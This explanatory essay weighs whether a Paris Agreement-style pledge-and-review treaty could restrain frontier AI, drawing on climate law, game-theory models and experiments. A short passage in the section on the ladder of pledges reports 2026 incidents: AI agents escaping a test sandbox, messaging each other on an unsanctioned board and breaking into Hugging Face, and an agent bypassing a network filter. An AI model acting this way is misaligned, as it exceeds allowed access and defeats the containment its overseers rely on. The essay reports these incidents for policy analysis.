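# Pledge-and-review as a model for an AI treaty

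## What pledge-and-review is and how the Paris Agreement does it

Pledge-and-review is a treaty design in which each state sets its own commitment and the other states review what it reports. The best-known example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Could governments build an AI safety treaty the same way, and would it hold back the development of dangerous AI systems or only produce reports about them?

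Writers on AI policy draw different lessons from climate diplomacy. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, an essay in Harvard International Review, argues that letting states set their own targets drew more than 190 parties into the Paris Agreement, though it concedes that states may pledge little and rely on the efforts of others. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, treats the agreement mainly as a warning. Perlo argues that governments spent 21 years of annual conferences on a "meager pact" with non-binding emission cuts, and that they should start work on binding, enforceable AI agreements at once. Judging between these views requires knowing what the Paris Agreement obliges a state to do, which is more than people commonly suppose in some respects and less in others.

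### From Kyoto to Paris

The Paris Agreement sits under an older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, whose members meet as the Conference of the Parties (COP). The Convention's general objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level. Governments first tried to turn this into numerical targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, negotiating the targets together and listing them in an annex. Over the years 2008 to 2012, 37 developed states and economies in transition, along with the European Union, had to cut their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels. These targets were legally binding. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that missing a Kyoto target may amount to an internationally wrongful act, meaning a breach that makes one state answerable to others.

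Kyoto's weakness was its limited reach. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky 2016) estimates that the states with targets produced only about a quarter of global emissions when the Protocol came into force. China, as a developing country, had no target. American politicians, according to Perlo, objected to limiting their own economy while China's grew on coal, and the United States never ratified the Protocol. A second round of targets covered 2013 to 2020, but the amendment containing it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

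The Copenhagen conference of 2009 reversed the procedure. It produced a political agreement, the Copenhagen Accord, under which states put forward their own emission pledges. Many people had hoped for a new treaty and were bitterly disappointed. Still, Bodansky thinks that far fewer countries would have pledged anything if the Accord had made the pledges binding. A year later, in Cancún, the parties adopted the same approach in the formal UN process, again without legal force.

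The parties still had to fit self-set pledges into a treaty. At Durban in 2011 they agreed to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". The last part of that phrase had no accepted meaning, so both sides could accept it. By early 2015 most delegations assumed that the result would be a treaty, and the argument moved to the pledges. The United States, China and India had already rejected Kyoto-style targets, which ruled out a duty to "achieve" the pledges. The European Union proposed a duty to "implement" them, but the Americans thought this too close to "achieve". They also opposed it because they wanted only obligations that a president could accept on his own authority, without a new Senate vote. The compromise imposed fairly strict procedural duties but let each government choose the content of its pledge. Pledges were already coming in by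 the time the parties adopted the Agreement on 12 December 2015. In the UNFCCC decision adopting it, the parties welcomed these pledges and invited the remaining states to send theirs.

### The cycle, step by step

Whether a clause binds a state depends on its verb and its grammatical subject. According to Bodansky, "shall" normally creates a legal duty and "should" a recommendation, while "will" records what the parties expect of one another. "Each Party" puts a duty on every state individually, while "Parties" may put it only on the group. This wording mattered so much to negotiators that the last issue they settled in Paris was a mistaken "shall" in Article 4.4, on developed countries' targets, where they had meant "should".

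The cycle starts from the common goal in Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, which is to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The Court reads the parties' later decisions as having made 1.5 °C the primary goal. The goal applies to the parties collectively, so no single state breaks the Agreement merely because warming exceeds those limits. Judges use the goal indirectly, to interpret the duties of individual states.

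Each state then writes its pledge, the nationally determined contribution or NDC. Under Article 4.2, every party must prepare, communicate and maintain successive NDCs that it intends to achieve. This duty is binding, so a state that files nothing is in breach. Article 4.2 does not specify what an NDC must contain. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, governments failed to agree on guidance for the features of NDCs and deferred the item to their next session (Chatterjee and Kung, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026). The Court has held, however, that an NDC's content also matters and that filing one as a formality does not satisfy Article 4.

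Article 4.3 adds progression, often called the ratchet. Each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last one and reflect the state's highest possible ambition. Because the verb is "will", this is an expectation under Bodansky's scheme, and the Court likewise wrote of "expectations and standards". The Agreement doesn't define how to measure progression, so a government that swaps one kind of target for another can usually claim that the new one goes further, and outsiders may struggle to prove otherwise. Article 4.11 also lets a state revise its NDC at any time to raise its ambition. The Agreement neither expressly permits nor expressly bans lowering an NDC.

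The rules on timing are firmer. Under Article 4.9, each party "shall" communicate an NDC every five years, and the secretariat records the NDCs in a public registry. States must also submit them nine to twelve months before the relevant COP, which gives other governments time to read the pledges before the meeting. That deadline comes from the decision that adopted the Agreement, and Bodansky counts it as binding because Article 4.9 refers to the decision by number.

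The Agreement's most demanding obligations are the reporting requirements in Article 13. Every party must regularly provide an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, compiled by agreed scientific methods, and the information others need to track its progress towards its NDC. The parties have taken "regularly" to mean at least every two years, with exceptions for the least developed countries and small island states. Technical experts then review the report, and the state must take part in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress" with the other parties. These obligations are binding, but Article 13.3 requires that they be implemented in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty". The reviewers examine whether the state is carrying out and achieving its NDC, whether its information follows the agreed rules, and where it could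 improve. They do not assess whether the NDC was ambitious enough in the first place.

Article 14 requires the conference of the parties, as an institution, to hold a global stocktake every five years, beginning in 2023, to assess collective progress towards the long-term goals. A stocktake can show how far all the NDCs together fall short of 1.5 °C, but it assigns no state a share of the shortfall. Its outcome is meant to inform the next round of NDCs "in a nationally determined manner", so each government decides for itself whether to respond to a bad stocktake with a stronger pledge.

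The last element is the Article 15 committee, which helps states implement the Agreement and promotes compliance. It is made up of experts and reports to the parties every year. It must work in a way that is "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the article gives it no power to impose sanctions.

Article 27 rules out reservations, so a state cannot join the Agreement and exempt itself from the parts it dislikes. Under Article 28, a state can give notice that it is leaving once the Agreement has been in force for that state for three years, and the exit takes effect a year later. In *What the Paris Agreement Was Built to Do*, Cogswell (2026) finds that after a decade of the Agreement, projected warming has fallen from more than 4 °C to less than 3 °C, global emissions are still rising, and the United States is withdrawing from both the Agreement and its parent Convention.

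### Conduct and result

Suppose a state's NDC promises to cut emissions to 40 per cent below their 2005 level by 2035, but in 2035 they are only 30 per cent below. Has the state broken international law?

Missing the same target under Kyoto would have been a breach, because Kyoto targets were obligations of result, which require a state to reach a certain outcome however hard it tries. Under Paris, missing the target is not in itself a breach. The second sentence of Article 4.2 requires a state to "pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving the objectives of its NDC. This is an obligation of conduct, a duty to take certain steps, and the Court's test is whether the state used all the means at its disposal. A government that taxed carbon and closed coal plants, but missed its target because of an unexpected boom in heavy industry, has probably complied. If it had published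 the same NDC and done nothing to achieve it, it would have been in breach well before 2035. A government that met the full 40 per cent target but never submitted an emissions inventory would also be in breach, because the duty to report is an obligation of result.

In 2016 Bodansky argued that the sentence gave no individual state a duty to implement or achieve its NDC. He wrote that to "pursue" measures is less than to implement them, and that a similar clause in the 1992 Convention, also built around an "aim", had generally not counted as a legal obligation. He also noted that the sentence's subject is the plural "Parties" and that it refers only to achieving the "objectives" of the NDC, "whatever that might mean". In 2025 the Court gave more weight to "shall" and held that the sentence binds each party individually. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025)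 describes the resulting duty as one of "best efforts". The opinion changed the law somewhat, though an advisory opinion cannot compel anyone. Bodansky and the Court still agree that a state has no duty to meet its own target.

The distinction between obligations of result and obligations of conduct would also apply to any AI treaty on this model. Its equivalent of an NDC would be a national AI commitment, a safety commitment that a state writes for itself and submits under the treaty. A state might promise, for example, that no company on its territory will release a powerful model before outside specialists have tested it. If this is an obligation of result, a single untested release puts the state in breach. If it is an obligation of conduct, the state has complied if it passed the law, inspected the companies and fined offenders, even if one company released an untested model anyway.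 In climate policy, falling short is often tolerable, since a state that cuts emissions by 30 per cent after promising 40 has still achieved three quarters of the promised cut. But a single release of a sufficiently dangerous model might do most of the harm that the pledge was meant to prevent.

### Frontier AI and the ladder of pledges

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same amount in 2015 and 2035, but a model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next. People who draft rules for AI therefore look for something measurable to stand in for "most capable". One candidate is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Another is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack unaided,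 at which a developer or a state has said that extra safeguards apply.

Frontier AI development is also concentrated in a few countries. Perlo points out that a handful of nations, chiefly the United States and China, control the most advanced computing resources, and he doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter as much to AI as they do to emissions. In a treaty with 190 parties, the great majority of national AI commitments would therefore come from states with no frontier development to limit.

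National AI commitments could range roughly from telling others about an activity, which demands almost nothing, to forbidding it, which demands a lot. In the last column, "restraint" means forgoing or delaying AI development that a state or its companies would otherwise have carried out.

| Pledge | What the state would promise | Does it involve restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | To share information on its developers' largest training runs, test results and accidents | No |
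| Testing | To have specialists examine each frontier model for dangerous abilities | Only while training or release waits for the results |
| Safeguards at a capability threshold | To require stronger security and controls once a model reaches a stated level of danger | Only if developers must stop when the safeguards are not ready |
| Pause | To halt some frontier training or release for a time | Yes, if developers would otherwise have gone ahead |
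| Cap on training | To forbid training runs above a stated amount of training compute | Yes, if somebody would otherwise have exceeded the cap |

Even a testing pledge can require restraint, if developers must hold a model back until the results are in. Whether a threshold pledge does depends on its wording. A state that promises to "apply extra safeguards to models that can do this" takes on some expense, while one that promises to "not allow such models until the safeguards work" has to wait, possibly for a long time, when a rival may not. Two governments could make these different promises and describe them in the same words at a summit.

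The name of a pledge is therefore a poor guide to its effect. A state that promised to cap training runs at ten times the size of any that anyone has planned could keep that promise for years. Its compliance, meaning whether it did what it promised, would be perfect, but the depth of the promise, meaning how far it moves behaviour from what the state would have done anyway, would be zero. A modest-sounding testing rule with a six-month queue would hold back development more than that cap or a week-long pause. An NDC can also lack depth, if a government pledges an emissions path that its economy was going to follow anyway.

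At the COP31 climate talks, Turkey launched the Antalya AI Pledge, which covers the electricity, water and emissions of data centres but not the dangers of the models that run in them. Signatories to the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* affirm that its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations", so it resembles the Copenhagen Accord more than the Paris Agreement. It had 90 endorsements at launch, nine of them from countries. According to The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech* (2026), Alibaba was the only large technology company among the endorsers.

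Until the events of 2026, the upper part of the ladder was mostly a subject for campaigners and academics. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The same summer Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models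 breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said that it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Between the two pauses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments.

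Measured against the ladder, these pauses were real restraint that the companies chose themselves. No government had promised another that they would happen, and no competitor was obliged to match them or wait for them to end. At the end of September, Donald Trump, whose country is home to both companies, vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

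## The case for letting states set their own AI commitments

A government that vows never to "stifle" AI is unlikely to sign a treaty that caps it, but it might sign one that lets it set its own commitments. The case for pledge-and-review starts from this point, and its strongest form concedes that the first round of pledges would be weak. The case then depends on whether a treaty that nearly every state joins would achieve more, over several rounds, than a strict one that the important states refuse to join.

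### How the cycle would work for AI

In *What AI Governance Demands* (2026), Ana Palacio, Spain's foreign minister from 2002 to 2004, calls for an "AI Paris Agreement". She praises the climate treaty for combining voluntary commitments with mutual pressure, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation.

In an AI version of the Paris cycle, a government might pledge to have every model trained with more than a stated amount of compute tested. Every two years it would report how many models exceeded that threshold, what the testers found and what accidents occurred. Foreign experts would review the report, other governments would question it, and every few years a stocktake would compare all the reports with the common goal. Each government would then file a stronger commitment, perhaps with a lower compute threshold or a duty to hold a model back until the testers approve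 it.

Palacio wants a hybrid rather than pure pledge-and-review, arguing from nuclear non-proliferation that states that do not trust one another also need testing, limits and verification. The agreement would contain common definitions of a frontier model, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting and shared evaluation standards. It would also protect model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and require independent testing of systems that could endanger cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decisions. Technical bodies would keep these rules up to date, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments. Palacio does not specify the consequences or say who would vote for them.

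Mahaseth, Choudhary and Setia (2026) also propose a hybrid in *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a paper for a conference at the National University of Singapore. They reason that imposing goals does not bring in more states, but that letting states set goals with complete freedom does not bring results. They therefore suggest an agreement similar to Paris, with separate layers for different domains of AI. States would implement these in phases, and developing countries would receive allowances and technical help.

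Some of these additions place little burden on a state. Common definitions, for instance, mainly make the reports comparable. Mandatory incident reporting is a heavier burden, because a government would have to disclose failures that its companies or armed forces would rather keep secret. Consequences for ignored commitments come close to the duty to "achieve" a pledge, which the United States, China and India refused to accept before Paris. So the more a hybrid requires of states, the less its supporters can rely on the argument that states will join because they write the terms themselves.

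### Why states might join

The growth in membership from Kyoto to Paris supports that argument in climate policy, but there is less evidence from AI. More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at the AI summit of February 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty, had 18 countries and the European Union as signatories as of March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). But the New Delhi text is a joint declaration, so it provides little evidence about self-set pledges. States also sometimes decline light texts, as the United States and the United Kingdom did with the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

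The US and China, the two leading AI powers, both have reasons to prefer to set their own commitments. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, notes that US policy has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Some scholars cited in Harvard International Review believe that China stayed out of the Council of Europe convention to keep its distance from Western rule-making and to become a rule-maker itself. A commitment that Beijing writes for itself would be compatible with both aims. *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) treats pledge-and-review as the normal way of providing global public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay.

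This argument assumes that states stay out of treaties because they dislike terms written by others. A government may instead object to foreigners examining its laboratories, and letting it write its own pledge won't help much with that, since the reporting and review remain.

### When shallow pledges add up to more

In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2020), the economist Bård Harstad modeled whether the additional members would make up for the weaker promises in climate policy. In his model, each state can contribute to a public good that benefits all of them. Only contributions beyond business as usual count, so the model measures depth.

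The two kinds of treaty differ in one number, *w*, the weight a state gives to other states' interests when it sets its own contribution. In Kyoto-style bargaining, each concession depends on the concessions of others, and Harstad sets *w* at 1, so a state counts others' interests as fully as its own. Under pledge-and-review, no offer depends on any other, and *w* is smaller. It stays above zero because a government still has to worry that others will reject a low pledge and delay the whole agreement.

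Suppose that each unit a state contributes is worth one unit to every other member, and that contributing *x* units costs the state *x*²/2. In a treaty with *n* members, each contributes *w* × (*n* − 1), where *w* is the weight its contribution gives to the other members' gains. With eleven members and *w* = 1, each contributes 10 units, for a total of 110. With *w* = 0.2, each contributes 2, for a total of 22, and each member's net gain falls from 50 to 18. So if membership is fixed, the critics of pledge-and-review are right.

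States can stay out, though, and still benefit from what the others contribute. In a strict treaty (*w* = 1) with four members, each contributes 3 and has a net gain of 4.5. If one leaves, the other three contribute 2 each, and the deserter gains 6 while contributing nothing, so it will leave. With three members nobody gains by leaving, so a strict treaty stays at three. When *w* is 0.2, the pledges require so little that a group of up to eleven members holds together. In general, the largest group that holds together has 1 + 2/*w* members, rounded down.

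| States whose contribution matters | Strict bargain (*w* = 1) | Self-set pledges (*w* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven, with no way to stay out | 11 × 10 = 110 | 11 × 2 = 22 |
| Eleven, free to stay out | 3 × 2 = 6 | 11 × 2 = 22 |
| Five, free to stay out | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 |
| Two, free to stay out | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |

In the second row, each member contributes as much as a member of the strict treaty would, but there are eleven members instead of three. Self-set pledges produce a larger total contribution because they bring in states that would otherwise have contributed nothing.

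The third row shows that pledge-and-review loses its advantage when few states matter. The three states that would have formed the strict treaty still do better with pledges (a net gain of 2.88 each, against 2) because two former outsiders now share the work. But the five states' combined gain is lower, at 14.4 against 18. This agrees with Harstad's general finding that the committed members of a treaty will want to switch to pledge-and-review sooner than is best for the world. Enthusiasm among the founding members of an AI treaty would therefore be poor evidence that they had chosen the right design.

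The last row is the most damaging when applied to AI. If frontier development mainly involves the United States and China, both have reason in the model to join the strict treaty, so lenient terms attract nobody new and only weaken the promises. The argument holds only if many states matter and few of them would join whatever the terms. The first condition could be met if cheaper hardware and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) spread dangerous abilities widely. On the second, Harstad calculates that if pledge-and-review attracts 195 countries, those that would join whatever the terms should prefer it to a Kyoto-style bargain only when there are 28 of them or fewer.

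Pledge-and-review also adds countries' contributions together. This works for carbon, since a tonne that Norway cuts offsets a tonne that Poland emits. But careful testing in ten countries does not offset the release of a dangerous model in an eleventh, so the total may be a poor measure of protection against the worst risks.

Economists disagree about the climate result too. *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Schopf, 2021) compares the two designs in a related game. In a large set of the economies it considers, the Kyoto design left some countries better off and none worse off than pledge-and-review did, although far fewer countries joined it.

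Harstad's other argument for self-set pledges is that states are more likely to keep them without courts or sanctions. Such a pledge is easy to keep, and a state that breaks it risks losing the cooperation of a large group. But that risk deters only a state that will still need the others in the next round. A government that expected to win a decisive lead in AI might decide that it would not need them.

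The model also bears on how long each round should last. Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, explains that pledges fall behind the technology when rounds are long, while short rounds discourage investment because states anticipate the next negotiation. The best length is the same for both treaty designs. AI changes faster than power stations do, so outdated pledges are probably the bigger problem, and an AI treaty would need shorter rounds than the Paris Agreement's five years.

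### Learning from different national rules

Even governments that wanted to make AI safe would not know exactly what to require, including which tests catch the abilities that matter and how much compute should trigger those tests. A treaty that fixed the answers now could easily fix the wrong ones. Charles Sabel and David Victor make a similar argument about climate policy in *Fixing the Climate*. Under their alternative, which they call experimentalist governance, the parties agree on a broad, provisional goal, try different ways of reaching it, compare the results, and then revise the rules and sometimes the goal.

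Emissions trading is an example of such learning. According to Hale's *Catalytic cooperation* (2018), even the European Commission struggled to make its trading system run smoothly. China then drew on foreign expertise for its own system and tested it in some provinces before adopting it nationally. AI rules already vary. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) contrasts Canada's voluntary code and the G7's eleven voluntary commitments for developers with the European Union's binding AI Act. Regular reports under a treaty would let governments compare how such rules perform.

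But governments can learn only from what others publish. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. Although these were companies rather than states, this is a discouraging start for a scheme that depends on disclosure.

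The experiments must also produce results that people can interpret. If a carbon market issues too many permits, everyone can see the price fall. But a testing rule that misses a dangerous ability may seem to work for years, because serious accidents are rare and a country may avoid them by luck. Governments would learn more from near misses. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, gave other developers a case to check their own systems against. Under a pure pledge-and-review treaty, a state would have to report such an incident only if it had pledged to. Of Palacio's additions, mandatory incident reporting matters most to the learning argument.

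### First movers and their followers

Some states might act even if nobody else did. Under the usual theory of climate politics, this is irrational, because cutting emissions costs a state more than its own share of the benefit. In that theory, a state's gain from acting is the value it places on the collective result minus the cost of its contribution. Hale adds the private benefit a state gets from acting, such as cleaner air or a more secure energy supply, and allows all three amounts to differ between states and to change as more of them act.

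The obvious private benefit in AI is preventing accidents at home. If a country's hospitals, banks and electricity grid depend on AI models, its government has good reason to want those models tested, whatever other countries do. It also has reason to want laboratories on its territory to be secure. The private benefit of a pause is much less clear, because the state that pauses bears the whole loss from the delay while foreigners share the gain in safety. Palacio writes that the United States and China each believe that falling behind would leave them militarily, economically or politically vulnerable. In Hale's framework, that belief is a strong reason against restraint. A state with no frontier developers can protect itself mainly by controlling which foreign models its people use.

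Hale's second amendment concerns what happens after the first states act. California led the world in wind power in the 1980s and bought its turbines from Danish companies, which then interested their own government in the technology. Denmark and later Germany introduced generous incentives, creating a market large enough to drive down costs. Between 1970 and 2000, California spent $986 million on wind research and subsidies, Denmark $709 million and Germany $1.9 billion, and the cost of wind power fell by 85 per cent. Soon China and Texas, neither known for green politics, were installing more of it than California or Europe.

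If each new participant makes the next one's decision easier, a chain reaction can follow. Suppose one state acts alone, a second is willing to act once one has, and a third once two have. All three will eventually act, but if no state is willing to be second, the chain stops at one. Hale concludes that having more participants can help, because such gaps become less likely. This is an argument for inviting 190 countries to an AI treaty even though only a few of them have frontier developers.

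In AI, the closest parallel to the falling cost of wind power is the cost of checking models. One government might spend a great deal developing a reliable test for hacking ability, which the next could run for very little. Training inspectors and writing standards should get cheaper in the same way. But a state that cancels a training run doesn't make it easier for its rival to do the same, and may make it harder, because the rival now has a chance to take the lead. Catalytic cooperation could therefore spread reporting and testing pledges widely without moving any state towards more demanding commitments such as pauses and caps.

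Hale recognises a limit of this kind. Even a small state benefits from its own effort when every contribution does some good, but it gets no share of the collective benefit by acting alone when nothing improves until contributions reach a threshold. Holding back a dangerous kind of AI model probably has such a threshold, because every capable state may have to take part. In the published version of *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020), Hale claims only that "important elements" of climate mitigation fit the catalytic pattern.

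Sharing the benefits of early action can also make outsiders less eager to join. According to a summary of climate research from the London School of Economics, the expected number of signatories is 40 per cent lower when members share clean-energy innovations with countries outside the agreement, although those countries would later adopt the technology anyway. An AI treaty that gave away its safety tools might attract fewer members but still spread good practice.

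### Opponents at home

Free-riding may not be the main obstacle. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, drew on quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for the free-rider account of climate politics weak compared with its influence. They emphasize distributive conflict within each country between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, restate the argument as two tests. If free-riding were the real problem, states would match one another's policies, and they would do nothing until a formal agreement restrained the free-riders. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that states have done neither.

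If they are right, a self-set pledge is a sensible tool. A government can choose a promise it can get through its own parliament, then use that promise against opponents at home. Hale adds that early policies create industries with an interest in keeping them, as wind subsidies did. In AI these might be companies that test models or secure data centres, and they would be a little stronger at each new round of pledges.

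The two tests may not settle the matter, however. In Harstad's model, a state without a treaty still cuts its emissions until a further cut would cost it more than it gains, whatever other states do. Some unmatched unilateral action would therefore occur even if states were free-riding. Oppenheimer (2021) takes a middle position and considers some domestic political consensus necessary for tackling free-riding, which implies that governments have to deal with both domestic politics and free-riding.

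In AI, the domestic conflict over regulation is hard to separate from competition between countries. A demanding safety rule would hurt a few large developers and their investors and benefit the public at large, so one would expect a domestic fight much like the one over fossil fuels. But the developers have an argument that also persuades people with no stake in their profits. Harvard International Review reports that many Americans believe more AI governance at home could give Chinese firms a "leg up". A coal company could make a similar argument about Chinese steel, but few people feared that a foreign lead in coal would decide a war. A domestic compromise cannot answer the developers' argument, because the answer depends on what China does.

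## The case that self-set commitments bring reports and no restraint

Critics of pledge-and-review expect that most governments would avoid pledges that required much sacrifice, even if all of them had overcome domestic opposition and sincerely wanted to reduce the dangers of frontier AI. Each would hope that the others held back while its own companies carried on, and a treaty that lets states write their own pledges does little to change that incentive. The treaty would then produce reports, reviews and stocktakes while AI development continued as before.

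### The free-rider game

Suppose ten states can each contribute up to 10 units of restraint, for instance by delaying training runs. A state loses 1 for each unit it contributes, but the unit makes the world slightly safer, which is worth 0.2 to each of the ten states, including the contributor. The numbers are invented, but the argument holds whenever a state's loss from contributing a unit is greater than its own gain and smaller than the whole group's gain.

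A state that makes one unit pays 1 and gets back 0.2, a net loss of 0.8. The loss is the same whatever the other nine do, so each state does best by contributing nothing. Yet each unit is worth 2 to the group, twice its cost. If all ten contribute in full, they make 100 units, which are worth 20 to each state. Each state pays 10, so it ends up 10 better off than if nobody had contributed.

| States contributing all 10 units | Net gain of each contributor | Gain of each state that contributes nothing |
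|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −8 | 2 |
| Five | 0 | 10 |
| Nine | 8 | 18 |
| Ten | 10 | – |

A state that drops out of full cooperation raises its gain from 10 to 18. The first state to contribute loses 8, and contributors break even only once there are five of them.

Under pledge-and-review, a state in this position would pledge zero or, to look better, whatever it already planned to do. It would keep its pledge and report honestly, so reviewers would find nothing wrong. Criticism could change the result only if it lowered a state's payoff by more than 0.8 for every unit withheld. Reviewers who follow the Paris rules are poorly placed to do this because they do not judge how ambitious a pledge is.

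The game is less favorable to cooperation than Harstad's model, in which countries give up little to make their first contributions. Some AI safety measures also require little sacrifice, but they are not restraint if a government would have adopted them without a treaty.

Players who expect to meet again can also, in theory, sustain full cooperation by punishing defectors in later rounds. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that parties to a treaty can renegotiate, so they may drop a punishment that hurts them as well. If they can renegotiate, he argues, full cooperation may be out of reach for three or more players, though not for two. His theory therefore leaves more room for cooperation on AI than on climate if the United States and China are the only states that matter at the frontier and neither counts on a decisive lead.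 Proposals for pledges that depend on a rival's conduct rely on similar reasoning.

### Participation, depth and compliance

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that to overcome free-riding, a treaty must get states to join, get them to comply, and require substantial cuts. Barrett thinks it is easy to design a treaty that does one or two of these. Nearly every state joined the 1992 climate convention and all members complied, but it required no cuts. Kyoto required modest cuts, and the United States stayed out. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. After the American withdrawal, Canada and Japan also insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land before they would ratify. Granting it kept them in the treaty but reduced the cuts they had to make.

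VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* links this pattern to Barrett's 1994 prediction that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. Deeper promises are harder to enforce because they are more tempting to break and so need heavier punishments. Heavy punishments usually hurt the states that impose them, so governments don't believe the threat. A state can also escape punishment for breaking the rules by withdrawing from the treaty, unless leaving would hurt it too.

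Barrett's example of a regime that works is the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel, and the WTO's judges ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The threat was credible, and the United States never considered leaving the WTO, because it would have lost its trading privileges as a member.

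Pledge-and-review has nothing comparable, and Barrett's history suggests that countries may not keep deeper promises they set themselves. After a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make that cut, but none of them met the pledge.

He was equally severe about the Paris Agreement, which he thought had succeeded only because nobody negotiated the numbers. Columbia University's *Don't Be Bewitched by Paris Climate Change Deal* (2016) quotes his judgment that 25 years of climate negotiations had had an effect "basically very close to zero". That is hard to prove because, as Barrett himself pointed out in *From Copenhagen to Paris* (2015), nobody can observe business as usual, the emissions that would have occurred without an agreement. For the same reason, it is hard to prove that Paris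 caused the fall in projected warming that Cogswell reports.

Barrett prefers a broad but shallow treaty to a deep one with few members when the total cost of solving a problem falls as more states take part, as with climate change, so the trade-off between depth and participation does not by itself favour depth. Stavins and Barrett conclude in *Increasing Participation and Compliance in International Climate Change Agreements* that negotiators can choose only among second-best designs, because the cost-effective ones are unlikely to attract and hold enough states. Broad participation probably matters less for AI, since so few states have frontier developers.

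### Pledge-and-review in the laboratory

Barrett also tested the design directly in an experiment with Dannenberg, *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016). 195 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game for money in 39 groups of five. Each player held five black chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, which stood for cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Players could keep their chips or put them into a common pot, and every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to each member of the group.

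If the pot held 50 chips or fewer, a catastrophe cost every member €20. Above 50, the probability of catastrophe fell steadily, reaching zero only when the group had given up all 100 chips. A group had only 25 black chips, so it needed red ones to pass 50. Beyond that point, giving up a red chip was worth 45 cents to the player and €2.25 to the group, so players faced the same temptation as in the ten-state game.

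Each group first chose a target, the median of its members' proposals. The players then announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages, seeing everyone's figures after each one. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. Ten groups played only this game. In the rest, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Ten groups did so after the pledges, nine between the two contribution stages, and ten at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

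Review mostly changed what players said they would do. Groups that graded after the pledges or at the end set significantly higher targets than ungraded groups, and pledges rose in all three versions, though the evidence for some of these increases was weak. Contributions changed less. Grading after the pledges or at the midpoint had no significant effect on them. Grading at the end raised them by 19 per cent, a result of borderline significance (P = 0.112), and reduced the average probability of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. That reduction would be valuable if real, but with ten groups in each version the experiment was too small to show whether it was.

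Any benefit of review came indirectly. It raised the targets, higher targets led to higher pledges, and higher pledges led players to expect more of one another and so to contribute more. The groups that did well differed from the others much more in early action than in their targets:

| Chips the group contributed | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Average first-stage contribution per player | Average number of free riders |
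|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 12.6 | 0.09 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 9.2 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 5.8 | 1.66 |

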